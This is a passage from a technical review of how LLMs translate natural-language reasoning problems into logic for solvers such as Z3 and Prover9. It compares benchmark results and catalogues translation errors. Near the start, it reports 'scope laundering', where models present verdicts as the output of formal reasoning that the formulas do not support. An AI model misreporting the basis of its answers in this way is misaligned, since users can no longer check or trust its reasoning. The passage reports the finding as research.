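|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
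| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Z3 beat the direct answers only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With DeepSeek and Llama, it scored below the 48% that always answering Neutral would get. The labels follow the same definition of entailment that Z3 applies, so that definition can't have put Z3 at a disadvantage.

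Code that didn't run explains part of the deficit. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's. Missing assumptions explain more of the deficit, because Z3 returns Neutral when the formulas lack a fact that links the clause to the hypothesis. When the models answered directly, they tended to make the opposite error, finding entailments that depended on unstated assumptions.

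Claude's accuracy with Z3 is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported accuracy is 74.5%, but the six types of misclassification add up to 12% and there were no unusable outputs, which would imply an accuracy of 88%. At 88%, Z3 would beat every other method with Claude, including Claude's own judgement of the formulas.

For the other four models, the model's judgement of the formulas was more accurate than Z3's, but the model may not have based that judgement on the formulas. *Know Your Limits* introduces the term "scope laundering" for cases in which a model presents a verdict as the result of formal reasoning although Z3 gets Neutral from the formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without invalid outputs). Some of these verdicts match the label, perhaps because the model uses information from the clause that the formulas left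 out. But the formulas don't support these verdicts, so a reader can't use the formulas to check them.

### Why the results differ

Whether a solver helps depends on whether it prevents more errors in deduction than the translation introduces. A rough calculation makes this clearer. Suppose an answer depends on k premises and n steps of deduction. In prose, the model has to understand each premise, with probability r, and get each step right, with probability d. With a solver, it has to write a faithful formula for each premise, with probability q. If errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, the chances of success are:

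- Chain-of-thought: rᵏ × dⁿ
- Solver: qᵏ

If writing correct formulas is as easy as understanding the sentences, q equals r, and the solver's advantage depends only on dⁿ, the chance that the model gets all n steps right. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes three steps without error 97% of the time, but fifteen steps only 86% of the time. The solver's advantage would be small on short proofs and substantial on long ones, as it was in the tests by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke.

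In FOLIO and the contracts, the sentences are harder to formalize than to understand, so q is lower than r. Most of the deductions are also short, so the solver has few errors to prevent. The trip and meeting problems need a long search, but the models often got the constraints wrong, which a solver can't correct.

None of these studies tests the explanation directly, because none varies the length of the deduction and the difficulty of the wording independently. A direct test could rewrite each of the synthetic problems about bakers in several styles, from templated sentences to contract language, without changing the logic. If the explanation is right, the solver's lead should grow with the number of steps in every style and shrink as the wording gets harder.

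Such a test would also need newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model from 2026 in the five studies with solver results, and it appears only in the contract study, where the deductions are short. The depth results probably come from GPT-5, released in 2025. A model that makes fewer mistakes per step would need longer problems to benefit as much from a solver, but one that translates better would benefit more on ordinary text.

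## Where does translation into logic go wrong?

A translation into logic can fail even when every formula looks right on its own. In the LINC experiments, GPT-4 rarely misread an individual sentence. When it failed, it typically used predicates that didn't match across sentences or left out obvious facts that the text never stated.

### Formulas that the solver rejects

In LINC, syntax errors stopped 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of StarCoder+'s from running. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*, sorted the errors that open models such as LLaMA-2 made when they translated for Prover9. These are some of their examples:

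| Error | Formula | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced brackets | BeneficialTo(cherry, people) ⊕ On(cherry, warningList)) → ¬RedFruit(cherry) | The last bracket before the arrow closes nothing |
| Missing quantifier | BerkeleyCollege(x) ∧ ResidentialCollegeAt(x, yaleUniversity) | The formula doesn't say whether x is every object or some object |
| Unreadable symbol | Endowment(yale, 42.3 billion) | Prover9 can't read the amount |
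| Leftover prose | ∀x (Athlete(x) → ¬NeverExercises(x)) Never: does not exist a time | An English note follows the formula |
| Varying number of arguments | Sees(tiger, mouse) in one formula, Sees(mouse) in another | "Sees" needs two objects, and the second formula has only one |

Each formula in the last example is well formed by itself, so Thatikonda and colleagues call the error a semantic one that Prover9 happens to detect. Olausson and colleagues call it a syntax error, the most common one in LINC. In one case, GPT-4 used Summer as the name of both a property and an object.

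### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Other errors produce no message because the solver can run the formula. Thatikonda and colleagues give the sentence "All rabbits have fur" with this translation:

∃x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur))

The quantifier should be ∀. With ∃, the formula means that at least one object has fur if it is a rabbit. Anything that isn't a rabbit, such as a carrot, makes this true, so the premise gives the solver almost no information about rabbits.

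GPT-3.5 chose the wrong connective for "The departure and arrival can not be the same airport", in an example from LINC:

`all x. all y. (Departure(x) & Arrival(y) & -SameAirport(x, y))`

Because it uses "and" instead of "if … then", the formula means that everything is both a departure and an arrival, and that nothing is the same airport as anything, including itself. Olausson and colleagues suggest that this translation lacked the fact SameAirport(LGA, LGA), but that fact would contradict the formula.

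Brackets determine how much of a formula a quantifier covers. StarCoder+ translated "All quiet people are round" as `all x. Quiet(x) -> Round(x)`, with no brackets around the if-then part. Under the usual convention, "all x" covers only Quiet(x), so the formula begins "if everything is quiet".

The position of a negation matters in the same way. One FOLIO conclusion is "If Yuri is not an American basketball player ..." One of GPT-4's translations was ¬American(yuri) ∧ ¬BasketballPlayer(yuri), which replaces "if … then" with "and" and also puts the negation in the wrong place. Someone who is not an American basketball player could be an American who doesn't play, or a player from another country, so the "if" part should be ¬(American(yuri) ∧ BasketballPlayer(yuri)).

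A formula can also reverse a relation, as the reversed cockpit rule does. Pan and colleagues found a case in a golf tournament puzzle where 1 stands for first place and 5 for last. GPT-4 translated "Dan finished above Eve" as `Dan > Eve`, which puts Dan behind her. It translated "Amy finished below Eve" and "Amy finished above Eli" correctly in the same puzzle, so the error was a slip rather than a misreading of the numbering.

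In another of their examples, GPT-4 turned "A Japanese game company created the game the Legend of Zelda" into JapaneseGameCompany(legend_of_zelda), which says that the game is a company. The sentence relates two things, so it needs a predicate with two arguments:

∃x (JapaneseGameCompany(x) ∧ Created(x, legend_of_zelda))

People make such mistakes too. Thatikonda and colleagues wrote a worked example for GPT-4o in which "Young, green people are rough" becomes two rules, one for young people and one for green people. The first rule makes someone who is young but not green rough, although the original sentence applies only to people who are both. In the same example, the formula for "If Anne is quiet then Anne is red" means that she is *not* red.

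### Predicates that don't match

A solver treats a predicate only as a symbol, whatever its name means in English. For example, GPT-4 translated the statement that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician using the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. The conclusion to test was German(HeinrichSchmidt). No formula connected the two predicates, so Prover9 could not prove that he was German.

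That predicate packs too much into one symbol, but a model can also split a phrase into too many parts. Lam and colleagues report that GPT-4o divided "Eastern wild turkey" into Eastern(x) and WildTurkey(x), although "Eastern" has meaning here only as part of the bird's name. Translating the same story, GPT-4 in Logic-LM wrote WildTurkey(eastern), which treats "eastern" as the name of an individual turkey, but elsewhere in that translation it used the predicate EasternWildTurkey.

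How finely to divide a phrase depends on the rest of the problem. "Nazi German politician" has to be split because the conclusion is only about being German, while "Eastern wild turkey" has to stay whole because it is one of six types listed in the story. A model therefore can't determine the correct translation of a sentence from that sentence alone. Thatikonda and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained LLaMA-2 13B to translate FOLIO problems one formula at a time. Accuracy was 35% when the model was given the whole problem and its own earlier formulas, but 21% when it was given each sentence with only the list of predicates.

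Small differences in wording also separate predicates that should be the same:

- GPT-3.5 wrote FourSides(x) for "All squares have four sides" and FourSided(x) for "All four-sided things are shapes".
- GPT-4 used NotLiveAtHome alongside ¬LiveAtHome, and a solver can't tell that they mean the same.
- A model in the tests by Thatikonda and colleagues wrote ¬High for one place and Low for another.

The prompts contain a similar error. Logic-LM and Thatikonda and colleagues both used a worked example that introduces the predicate Quiet(x) but later contains the misspelling Quite(Anne).

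The reverse problem occurs when one predicate stands for two different things. GPT-3.5 wrote Flies(Susan, LGA) for the premise that Susan flies *to* LGA airport and also for the conclusion that she flies *from* it. The conclusion therefore repeats a premise, although the correct answer is False. (Olausson and colleagues list Prover9's answer as Uncertain, which doesn't fit these formulas.)

One translation can have several mismatches. In one FOLIO problem, Barutin Cove is on the coast of Snow Island, which belongs to a group of islands in Antarctica. The conclusion is that Antarctica has at least one cove named after a place in Bulgaria. Olausson and colleagues point out that GPT-4 never wrote Cove(BarutinCove). Even with that fact, the solver could not show that the cove is in Antarctica, because GPT-4 used the predicate On to place the cove on Snow Island, while the rule that extends a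 location from a small place to a larger one uses only In.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Writers omit what their readers already know. One FOLIO problem says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both sentences carefully:

- `all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge))`
- `Reads(Harry, Walden)`

The rule has three conditions, and the formulas establish only one. The text calls *Walden* a book, so a careful translation would include Book(Walden). But the text doesn't state that Harry is a person, because readers can infer it. The solver needs both facts to apply the rule.

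In a similar problem, the rules concern animals, but the text never says that KiKi is an animal. GPT-4 also used Like(Jane, x) in one rule and NotLike(Jane, x) in another, so adding Animal(KiKi) would not have fixed the translation.

A model creates more of these gaps when it follows the wording of a rule more closely. If GPT-4 had left Person(x) out of the rule about books, the solver would have needed one fewer fact. But the looser formula would also have implied that a dog gains knowledge if it reads a book, which is harmless in this story but isn't what the sentence means. A model can instead add the missing fact itself, but it may invent a false one.

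### English with two readings

Some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. "Either A or B" may or may not allow both. Olausson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how FOLIO's reference formulas treat the phrase:

| Sentence in FOLIO | Does the reference formula allow both? |
|---|---|
| An animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel | Yes |
| A person either studies or teaches | Yes |
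| A man is either kind or evil | No |
| Ben is either from The Simpsons or funny | No |

The first and last rows look swapped, since nothing can be both a rabbit and a squirrel, but a character from The Simpsons can be funny. The prompt for LINC included several examples of "either … or", but the models still translated the phrase inconsistently.

Ambiguity also makes it hard to say what counts as an error. GPT-3.5 translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as `Not(And(FromEarth(marvin), FromMars(marvin)))`. This formula rules out only that he comes from both planets, which is the most natural reading of the sentence. Lam and colleagues call the translation incorrect, mistakenly claiming that it entails that Marvin comes from neither. Their correction, "one or the other but not both", adds that he must come from one of the two. The story's writer may have intended that, but it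 doesn't follow from the sentence.

### Which errors remain in stronger models?

Syntax errors become rarer as models grow, but a translation that runs can still be wrong. Thatikonda and colleagues counted both kinds of failure on 203 FOLIO problems:

| Model | Syntax errors | Ran, wrong answer | Right answer | Right among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 95 | 59 | 49 | 45% |
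| LLaMA-2 70B | 19 | 113 | 71 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 35 | 73 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B after training on translations | 48 | 99 | 56 | 36% |

The larger LLaMA-2 model made a fifth as many syntax errors as the smaller one, but nearly twice as many of its translations ran and gave a wrong answer. Training had a similar effect on Mistral. After training mostly on 10,000 translated ProofWriter problems, it made half as many syntax errors on FOLIO but also got fewer answers right. On 600 ProofWriter problems, the trained model made no syntax errors and got only 13 answers wrong. It had learned to translate ProofWriter's templates, but this did not carry over to FOLIO's more natural English.

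On FOLIO in Logic-LM, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in both respects. In LINC's examples, which indicate what improved, GPT-4 avoided the mismatch between FourSides and FourSided and stated that Tom's licence plate is a licence plate, which GPT-3.5 had left out. Both models failed on the examples about Harry, KiKi, Heinrich Schmidt and Barutin Cove.

Thatikonda and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a newer model, to translate 15,000 ProofWriter problems and kept 10,424 of the translations, or 69%. They discarded the rest because the output was incomplete or badly formatted, Prover9 rejected the formulas, or the answer differed from ProofWriter's label. The 31% they discarded is a rough error rate, and GPT-4o would probably have done better if the worked example it had to follow had not contained mistakes.

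Later models almost never fail on ProofWriter. On other problems, their errors resemble GPT-4's. For example, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke blamed inconsistent predicate names for wrong answers in the stories about bakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong answers about the confidentiality agreements even though all its code ran. These findings suggest that errors of meaning persist longer than errors of syntax as models improve, but they don't measure how common each type is in current models.

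### How errors accumulate

The earlier calculation put the chance of translating all k premises faithfully at qᵏ, where q is the chance for a single premise and errors are independent. This chance falls quickly as the list of premises gets longer:

| Faithful per sentence | All of 5 premises | All of 19 premises |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 14% |
| 95% | 77% | 38% |
| 98% | 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% |
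| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A model that translates 98% of sentences correctly would still mistranslate at least one premise in nearly a third of problems with 19 premises. To get all 19 right in 90% of such problems, it could make only about one error per 180 sentences.

Mismatched predicates could accumulate even faster, because they involve pairs of sentences. Five sentences form 10 pairs, and 19 sentences form 171.

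LINC's results seem to contradict this arithmetic. GPT-4 scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, which averages 18.8 premises per problem, but 72.5% on FOLIO, which averages 5.3. If errors were independent and each one spoiled the answer, GPT-4 would have translated about 99.9% of sentences correctly in ProofWriter and 94% in FOLIO. These estimates are rough, partly because LINC votes over ten translations, but the difference in accuracy per sentence is large enough to matter much more than the number of premises.

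Part of the explanation is that ProofWriter's templated sentences are easier to formalize. Its vocabulary is also more uniform. It always calls blue things "blue", so formulas about them naturally share a predicate. FOLIO's writers vary their wording, and each variation can lead to mismatched predicates. ProofWriter's rules also apply to "someone" or "something", so they rarely depend on an unstated fact such as Harry being a person.

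Errors on ProofWriter are not independent either. A model that can translate "If someone is quiet then they are cold" can probably translate every other rule of that form. Suppose a model translates all 19 premises correctly in 98% of problems and all 19 incorrectly in the other 2%. It still translates 98% of sentences correctly, but it translates all the premises of a problem correctly 98% of the time, rather than the 68% expected if errors were independent. StarCoder+ made mistakes of this sort, leaving the same brackets out of differently worded rules.

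Finally, a mistranslated premise may not affect the answer, because a proof often uses only some of the formulas. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being translated correctly, the six formulas used for SatLM's answer about the bald eagle would all be correct 89% of the time. Syntax errors are an exception, because a solver rejects the whole translation even if the proof doesn't need the faulty formula.

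### The choice of formal language

The same model can translate a problem successfully into one formal language and fail in another. Lam and colleagues gave four models identical problems with one worked example, and changed only the solver and its language. The table shows accuracy in percent, counting translations that didn't run as wrong:

| Model | ProofWriter: Z3 | ProofWriter: Prover9 | ProofWriter: Pyke | FOLIO: Z3 | FOLIO: Prover9 |
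|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 32.5 |

On ProofWriter, the two GPT models did best with Prover9, while Gemini and Command R+ did best with Z3. The translations also failed in different ways. Only 75% of GPT-4o's translations for Z3 ran, but almost all of those gave the right answer. 87% of Gemini's translations for Prover9 ran, but more than a quarter of those gave a wrong answer.

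On FOLIO, Prover9 did best with every model. Z3 can express everything these problems require, so the difference came from the translations. Only 40% of GPT-4o's translations for Z3 ran, compared with 84% for Prover9. With four worked examples instead of one, the figures were 51% and 77%. Lam and colleagues think models find Prover9's language easier because it looks like textbook logic. Pyke could not be used because it has no exclusive "or", and it also offers little support for "there exists".

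Notation can affect accuracy even when the logic stays the same. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu tested seven models on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter with four formal languages. Two were notations for first-order logic, one with symbols such as ∀ and one with words such as "all", and Prover9 was the solver for both. Mean accuracy was 65.3% with symbols and 60.4% with words. Two forms of logic programming scored lower, with 53.9% for answer set programming and 45.8% for Pyke.

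The advantage of first-order logic over Pyke is clear, but the gap between the two notations, words and symbols, could be chance. Each average has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and which notation scored higher varied from model to model. With DeepSeek-V3, the largest chat model in the test, words averaged 84.1% and symbols 76.5%.

The prompt also had a strong effect on accuracy. Beiser and colleagues used eight styles of prompt, which differed in details such as the formatting of the worked example. In both notations, DeepSeek-V3 reached 100% with its best combination of prompt and dataset, far above its averages. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the limit on output length mattered too. With symbols, it averaged 21% when the limit was 2,048 tokens and 85% when the limit was ten times higher. Under the lower limit, its output often broke off before the translation was complete.

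### Matching the language to the problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, let GPT-4 choose a language for each problem. The prompt described what logic programming, first-order logic and constraints for Z3 are each good at. The table compares this with using one language throughout and with choosing at random. The last column is for a mixture of 100 problems from each dataset, and all scores are in percent:

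| Language | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming (Pyke) | 93.6 | 78.8 | 36.3 | 69.3 |
| First-order logic (Prover9) | 98.8 | 95.5 | 42.0 | 79.7 |
| Constraints (Z3) | 80.6 | 63.8 | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice | 88.8 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4's choice | 99.8 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 96.0 |

On the mixture of datasets, GPT-4's choice of language beat the best single language by 16 points. Within each dataset, it gained at most about one point over the best language for that dataset. Most of the benefit therefore came from recognizing the general type of problem, which Pan and colleagues had done by hand when they assigned a language to each dataset.

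Even these low scores overstate how well translation worked, because they appear to include random guesses for translations that didn't run. Only 32% of the first-order logic translations of LogicalDeduction problems ran, and 89% of those gave the right answer, or 28% of all the problems. Guessing among five options on the rest would add another 14 points, which gives the reported 42%.

Puzzles about order show why the language matters so much. "The raven is the third from the left" is a single constraint for Z3, `raven == 3`. Plain first-order logic has no built-in numbers, so "third" has to become a statement that exactly two objects are further left:

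∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ LeftOf(x, raven) ∧ LeftOf(y, raven) ∧ ∀z (LeftOf(z, raven) → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

The solver also needs premises about how a row works. Nothing is to the left of itself. If one object is to the left of a second, and the second is to the left of a third, the first is to the left of the third. Of any two different objects, one is to the left of the other. The translation must also include a premise that the raven and the quail are different birds, because two names in first-order logic can refer to the same object. The puzzle doesn't state any of these premises, so the model can leave one out.

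### What first-order logic expresses badly

Some sentences, such as "Flights to Oslo usually leave on time", lose part of their meaning in any straightforward first-order translation. With ∀, the formula would be false if even one flight left late, and with ∃, it would be true if even one left on time. No single formula built only from "is a flight to Oslo" and "leaves on time" can express "more than half of the flights leave on time" for every possible number of flights.

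People may also withdraw a conclusion based on "usually" when they learn more. A traveller expects tomorrow's flight to leave on time until they hear about a strike. With entailment, a conclusion that followed before still follows after a premise is added, because the new premise can only rule out situations, and the conclusion is true in all those that remain. Answer set programming, one of the languages that Beiser and colleagues tested, can however express a rule that holds unless there is evidence of an exception.

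"Should" causes a different problem. Suppose the text says "Pilots should check the fuel", and the model writes:

∀x (Pilot(x) → ChecksFuel(x))

If Ana is a pilot and forgets to check the fuel, the premises contradict each other, even though the English sentences are consistent, since an obligation can exist without anyone meeting it. The model could write ShouldCheckFuel(x) instead, much as MayEnter(x) expresses permission in the cockpit example. That works as long as the problem needs no reasoning about obligation or permission. But if the question is whether Ben is obliged to stay outside, the solver can't derive the answer from ¬MayEnter(ben) without another premise that connects permission to obligation. Deontic logics have such connections built in.

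Time is easier to express but requires more writing. If Ana was a licensed pilot in March but not in April, the formulas Pilot(ana) and ¬Pilot(ana) contradict each other. Adding a time to the predicate, as in Pilot(ana, march), resolves the contradiction, but the model then has to do the same for every other fact that can change and supply rules about which facts persist from one month to the next. Models often leave time out. For example, GPT-4 translated the conclusion that Harry is "smarter than before" as Smarter(Harry), which drops the comparison with his earlier self.

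Sentences about properties in general, such as "Ana has every quality that a good pilot needs", can also cause trouble. First-order quantifiers range over objects, not properties, so a translation has to treat each quality as an object that Ana can have. Olausson and colleagues point out that some problems need a higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties directly, and a different prover.

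Probability is perhaps the most serious gap, because so much ordinary reasoning depends on it. "Ben probably has a licence" rules out no situation, since Ben may or may not have one. Translating it as Pilot(ben) would make the licence certain, while leaving it out would lose the information that he probably has one. Pan and colleagues propose extending Logic-LM to probabilistic systems such as Markov logic networks, which attach a weight to each formula so that a situation in which the formula is false becomes less likely instead of impossible. But they also expect that languages with a more intricate grammar will be harder for a model to learn from a few examples in a prompt. A language that can express more of the English may therefore lead to more errors in the formulas.

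## How does a translation error show up in the answer?

If a translation loses information, the solver may answer Uncertain where the right answer is True or False. If a translation adds information, the solver may prove something that the text leaves open. In LINC's 2023 tests with GPT-4, missed proofs were far more common than false ones.

### Losing a premise

Adding a premise never undoes an entailment, a property that logicians call monotonicity. Removing or weakening a premise can only let more situations in. If the query is true in all of this larger set, it is also true in the smaller set that fits the original premises. Suppose P is the faithful set of premises, P′ a weaker one and Q a correctly translated query:

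If P entails P′, and P′ entails Q, then P entails Q.

A translation that only loses information can miss a definite answer, but it can't produce one that the faithful translation wouldn't also give. If the model leaves out "Ben is not a licensed pilot", the formulas allow a situation in which Ben has a licence and enters the cockpit, so "Ben may enter" changes from False to Uncertain.

Mismatched predicates have the same effect. When GPT-3.5 wrote FourSides in one formula and FourSided in another, the solver treated them as two predicates that may or may not mean the same thing. Every situation that fits the faithful formulas therefore still fits the mismatched ones, but so do situations in which the two properties differ.

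This argument depends on the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, losing the premise "Ana is a licensed pilot" makes that very statement False.

### Saying too much

Suppose the model translates the cockpit rule as ∀x (MayEnter(x) ↔ Pilot(x)), where ↔ means "exactly when". This formula keeps the original rule and adds that every licensed pilot may enter. "Ben may enter" is still False, but "Ana may enter" changes from Uncertain to True.

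A formula can become stronger when the model leaves words out. If "Licensed pilots on duty may enter" loses "on duty", the rule covers more people. Kim and colleagues list a dropped condition as an omission, although it adds information. Using one predicate for two relations also adds information. When GPT-3.5 wrote Flies(Susan, LGA) for both flying to and flying from the airport, a premise and the conclusion became the same formula.

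These are the possible effects when the query is correct and the solver finishes its search:

| The premises as translated | If the right answer is True or False | If the right answer is Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only weaker than the text | Right answer or Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Only stronger, without a contradiction | Right answer | Any answer |
| Weaker in one way and stronger in another | Any answer | Any answer |
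| Contradictory | True and False are both provable | True and False are both provable |

The reversed cockpit rule belongs in the third row. It proved that Ana may enter and lost the proof that Ben may not.

### Contradictory premises

Suppose the text also says that Ben held a licence until March, and the model writes Pilot(ben) without a date. The formulas now prove that Ana may enter, although the contradiction has nothing to do with her:

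1. Pilot(ben), from the new sentence.
2. Pilot(ben) ∨ MayEnter(ana), because an "or" formula is true if either part is.
3. ¬Pilot(ben), a premise.
4. MayEnter(ana), from lines 2 and 3.

Putting ¬MayEnter(ana) in line 2 would prove the opposite, and putting any other formula there would prove that formula. Logicians call this explosion. No situation makes contradictory premises all true, so no query has a countermodel.

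A program that stops after the first successful check would report True for "Ana may enter" and also for "Ana may not enter". It can detect the problem by always testing both the query and its negation. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a more direct test, which is to try to prove "False" in place of the conclusion.

The contradiction may come from the text itself. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove FOLIO conclusions true in one run and false in another. A language model then reviewed the cases where both attempts succeeded and attributed seven of them to contradictory premises in the dataset.

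### Errors in the query

Monotonicity offers no protection against an error in the query. A weaker query is easier to prove, and a stronger one is easier to refute. Here the premises are all faithful, and only the query is wrong:

| English conclusion | Right answer | Query as translated | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is a licensed pilot and may enter | Uncertain | Pilot(ana) ∨ MayEnter(ana) | True |
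| Ana or Ben may enter | Uncertain | MayEnter(ana) ∧ MayEnter(ben) | False |
| Ben may not enter | True | MayEnter(ben) | False |

GPT-4's translation of the FOLIO conclusion about Yuri could have reversed an answer in this way. "If Yuri is not an American basketball player, then Yuri is a basketball player" is equivalent to "Yuri is a basketball player." If he isn't an American player, the sentence makes him a player, and if he is an American player, he is a player anyway. One of GPT-4's queries was ¬American(yuri) ∧ ¬BasketballPlayer(yuri), which is false if he is a player. If the premises established that he is, the solver would answer False instead of True.

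The type of question matters too. Law school questions may ask which option *must* be true or which option *could* be true. A missing constraint makes more situations possible, so when the question is what could be true, an option that the text rules out may now pass:

| | Which option must be true? | Which option could be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint missing | Perhaps none passes | Perhaps several pass |
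| Constraints contradictory | All five pass | None passes |

Each question has exactly one right option, so if none or several pass, the translation has a fault. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this test to filter translations in *Draft-and-Prune*. On AR-LSAT, they had GPT-4 write 20 translations per question and took a vote on the answer. Accuracy was 45.1% without the filter and 78.4% with it.

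The filter was also tested on single translations. With GPT-4o and up to two repairs, about 97% of translations ran, but only 47% of those gave the right answer. In a separate run with the filter, 45% of questions had a usable translation, and 89% of those answers were right. The filter can't catch a wrong translation that lets exactly one option through. With GPT-4 and 20 translations, 16 of the 51 questions still answered wrongly had translations that passed the filter, but none of those translations gave the right option.

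### Precision and recall on FOLIO

If translations mostly lose information, a solver-based system should answer Uncertain too often but rarely give a wrong definite answer. Olausson and colleagues found this pattern with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On 182 FOLIO questions, their solver-based system, LINC, answered Uncertain 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain-of-thought.

When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time (its precision), compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But it correctly answered 60% of the questions whose label was True or False (its recall), compared with 75% for chain-of-thought.

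The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | LINC | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answers, right | 70 | 87 |
| Definite answers, wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Uncertain, right | 62 | 50 |
| Uncertain, wrong | 42 | 25 |
| No answer | 3 | 0 |

When LINC answered "Uncertain," it was wrong about 40% of the time. Most of LINC's mistakes were missed proofs, which is what we would expect from monotonicity if the translations mainly lose information.

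LINC's higher precision comes partly from giving fewer definite answers. Chain-of-thought gave about 32 more, with 17 more right and 15 more wrong. A fairer test would also let chain-of-thought withhold its least confident answers until both methods gave the same number, then compare precision. Olausson and colleagues didn't run this test, so the 12-point gap doesn't show how much of LINC's higher precision is due to the solver.

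The LINC paper attributes the pattern to translations that often drop information from the premises but rarely add false information. The pattern also appeared with the much smaller StarCoder+, where most of LINC's answers were Uncertain, while chain-of-thought answers were mainly True. It may persist in newer models, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reached about 94% precision on FOLIO when they wrote both the formulas and the proof.

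Translating contracts may produce more false definite answers than translating FOLIO problems, so we can't assume that high precision on FOLIO carries over. In their study of confidentiality agreements, Wang and colleagues found that models added premises with no basis in the text, such as obligations that continue after the agreement ends or assumptions about harm. They call such errors prevalent but don't give a rate.

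### When SatLM declines to answer

SatLM reports an error, a contradiction or several solutions instead of guessing. Ye and colleagues measured how much this helps with code-davinci-002, a model of the same generation as GPT-3.5. They compared coverage, the share of questions a method answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. The last column is calculated from their figures and gives the share of all failures in which the method returned no answer. All figures are in percent:

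| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Failures without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Sys | Python program | 95.8 | 45.2 | 7 |
| GSM-Sys | SatLM | 90.0 | 77.1 | 33 |
| GSM | Python program | 98.4 | 73.8 | 6 |
| GSM | SatLM | 93.0 | 77.2 | 25 |
| CLUTRR | Python program | 79.9 | 73.7 | 49 |
| CLUTRR | SatLM | 76.0 | 89.9 | 76 |

SatLM's selective accuracy was higher on all three datasets. On GSM-Sys it led by 32 points, and it still leads by 26 points (69.4% to 43.3%) if every unanswered question counts as wrong, so most of that lead doesn't come from declining to answer.

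SatLM gave a wrong answer without any warning on about a fifth of the problems in the two school sets. A likely reason is that a mistake usually replaces the right equation with a wrong one rather than just weakening it, and the system of equations often still has exactly one solution, as in the problem about Martin's bells.

A mistake is easier to detect when the formulas constrain one another. In one problem, a dog is 30 inches long, its tail is half as long as its body, and its head is a sixth as long as its body. The model left the body out of the total and took both fractions of the full 30 inches. Its formulas therefore made the tail 15 inches and the head 5 inches but required them to add up to 30, and Z3 reported the contradiction.

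Relations in a family constrain one another in the same way. In one CLUTRR story, Jeff is Gloria's brother, but the model recorded him as her brother and her as his daughter. On CLUTRR, 15.5% of SatLM's translations were contradictory, compared with 2.4% on GSM-Sys and 1.5% on GSM.

### When LINC and chain-of-thought disagree

LINC and chain-of-thought mostly failed on different FOLIO questions. At least one of them was wrong on 74 of the 182 questions, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty questions.

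The counts suggest that whether LINC gets a question wrong has little to do with whether chain-of-thought does. This is a weaker claim than Olausson and colleagues make when they describe the two methods as complementary. Without the 16 faulty questions, LINC was wrong on 34 of 166 and chain-of-thought on 29. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about six, and they shared five. This is only a rough check, because the counts still include the faulty questions that just one method got wrong.

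For each pair of methods, Olausson and colleagues also measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The share was 14% to 22% when LINC was paired with each of the three methods without a solver, and 52% to 56% when those three were paired with each other. Checking an answer with another prompt to the same model is therefore much more likely to repeat a mistake than checking it with a solver.

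These figures imply that LINC and chain-of-thought gave the same answer to about two thirds of the questions, and that 87% to 92% of those shared answers were right. Each method alone was right about three quarters of the time. At least one method had to be wrong on any question where they disagreed, so those are the questions to review first.

If LINC answers Uncertain and chain-of-thought gives a definite answer, the chain-of-thought may include a fact that the formulas lack, such as that Harry is a person, or it may contain a bad inference. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and concluded that the statement was false. LINC's answer of Uncertain was correct because the premises said that platypuses are mammals but not that mammals can't be reptiles.

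### Acting on the result

A failed run shows that something went wrong with the translation, the text or the search, but it gives no information about the query, so it makes sense to translate again or ask a person. Repairing a translation until it runs doesn't make it faithful. In one test, when Ni and colleagues allowed GPT-4o a third round of repairs, slightly more translations ran, but accuracy fell from 46% to 37%.

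An answer of Uncertain may mean that the text leaves the question open or that the translation lost something. A countermodel can help tell these apart. If Harry fails to gain knowledge only in situations where he isn't a person, the missing premise, that he is a person, is easy to spot.

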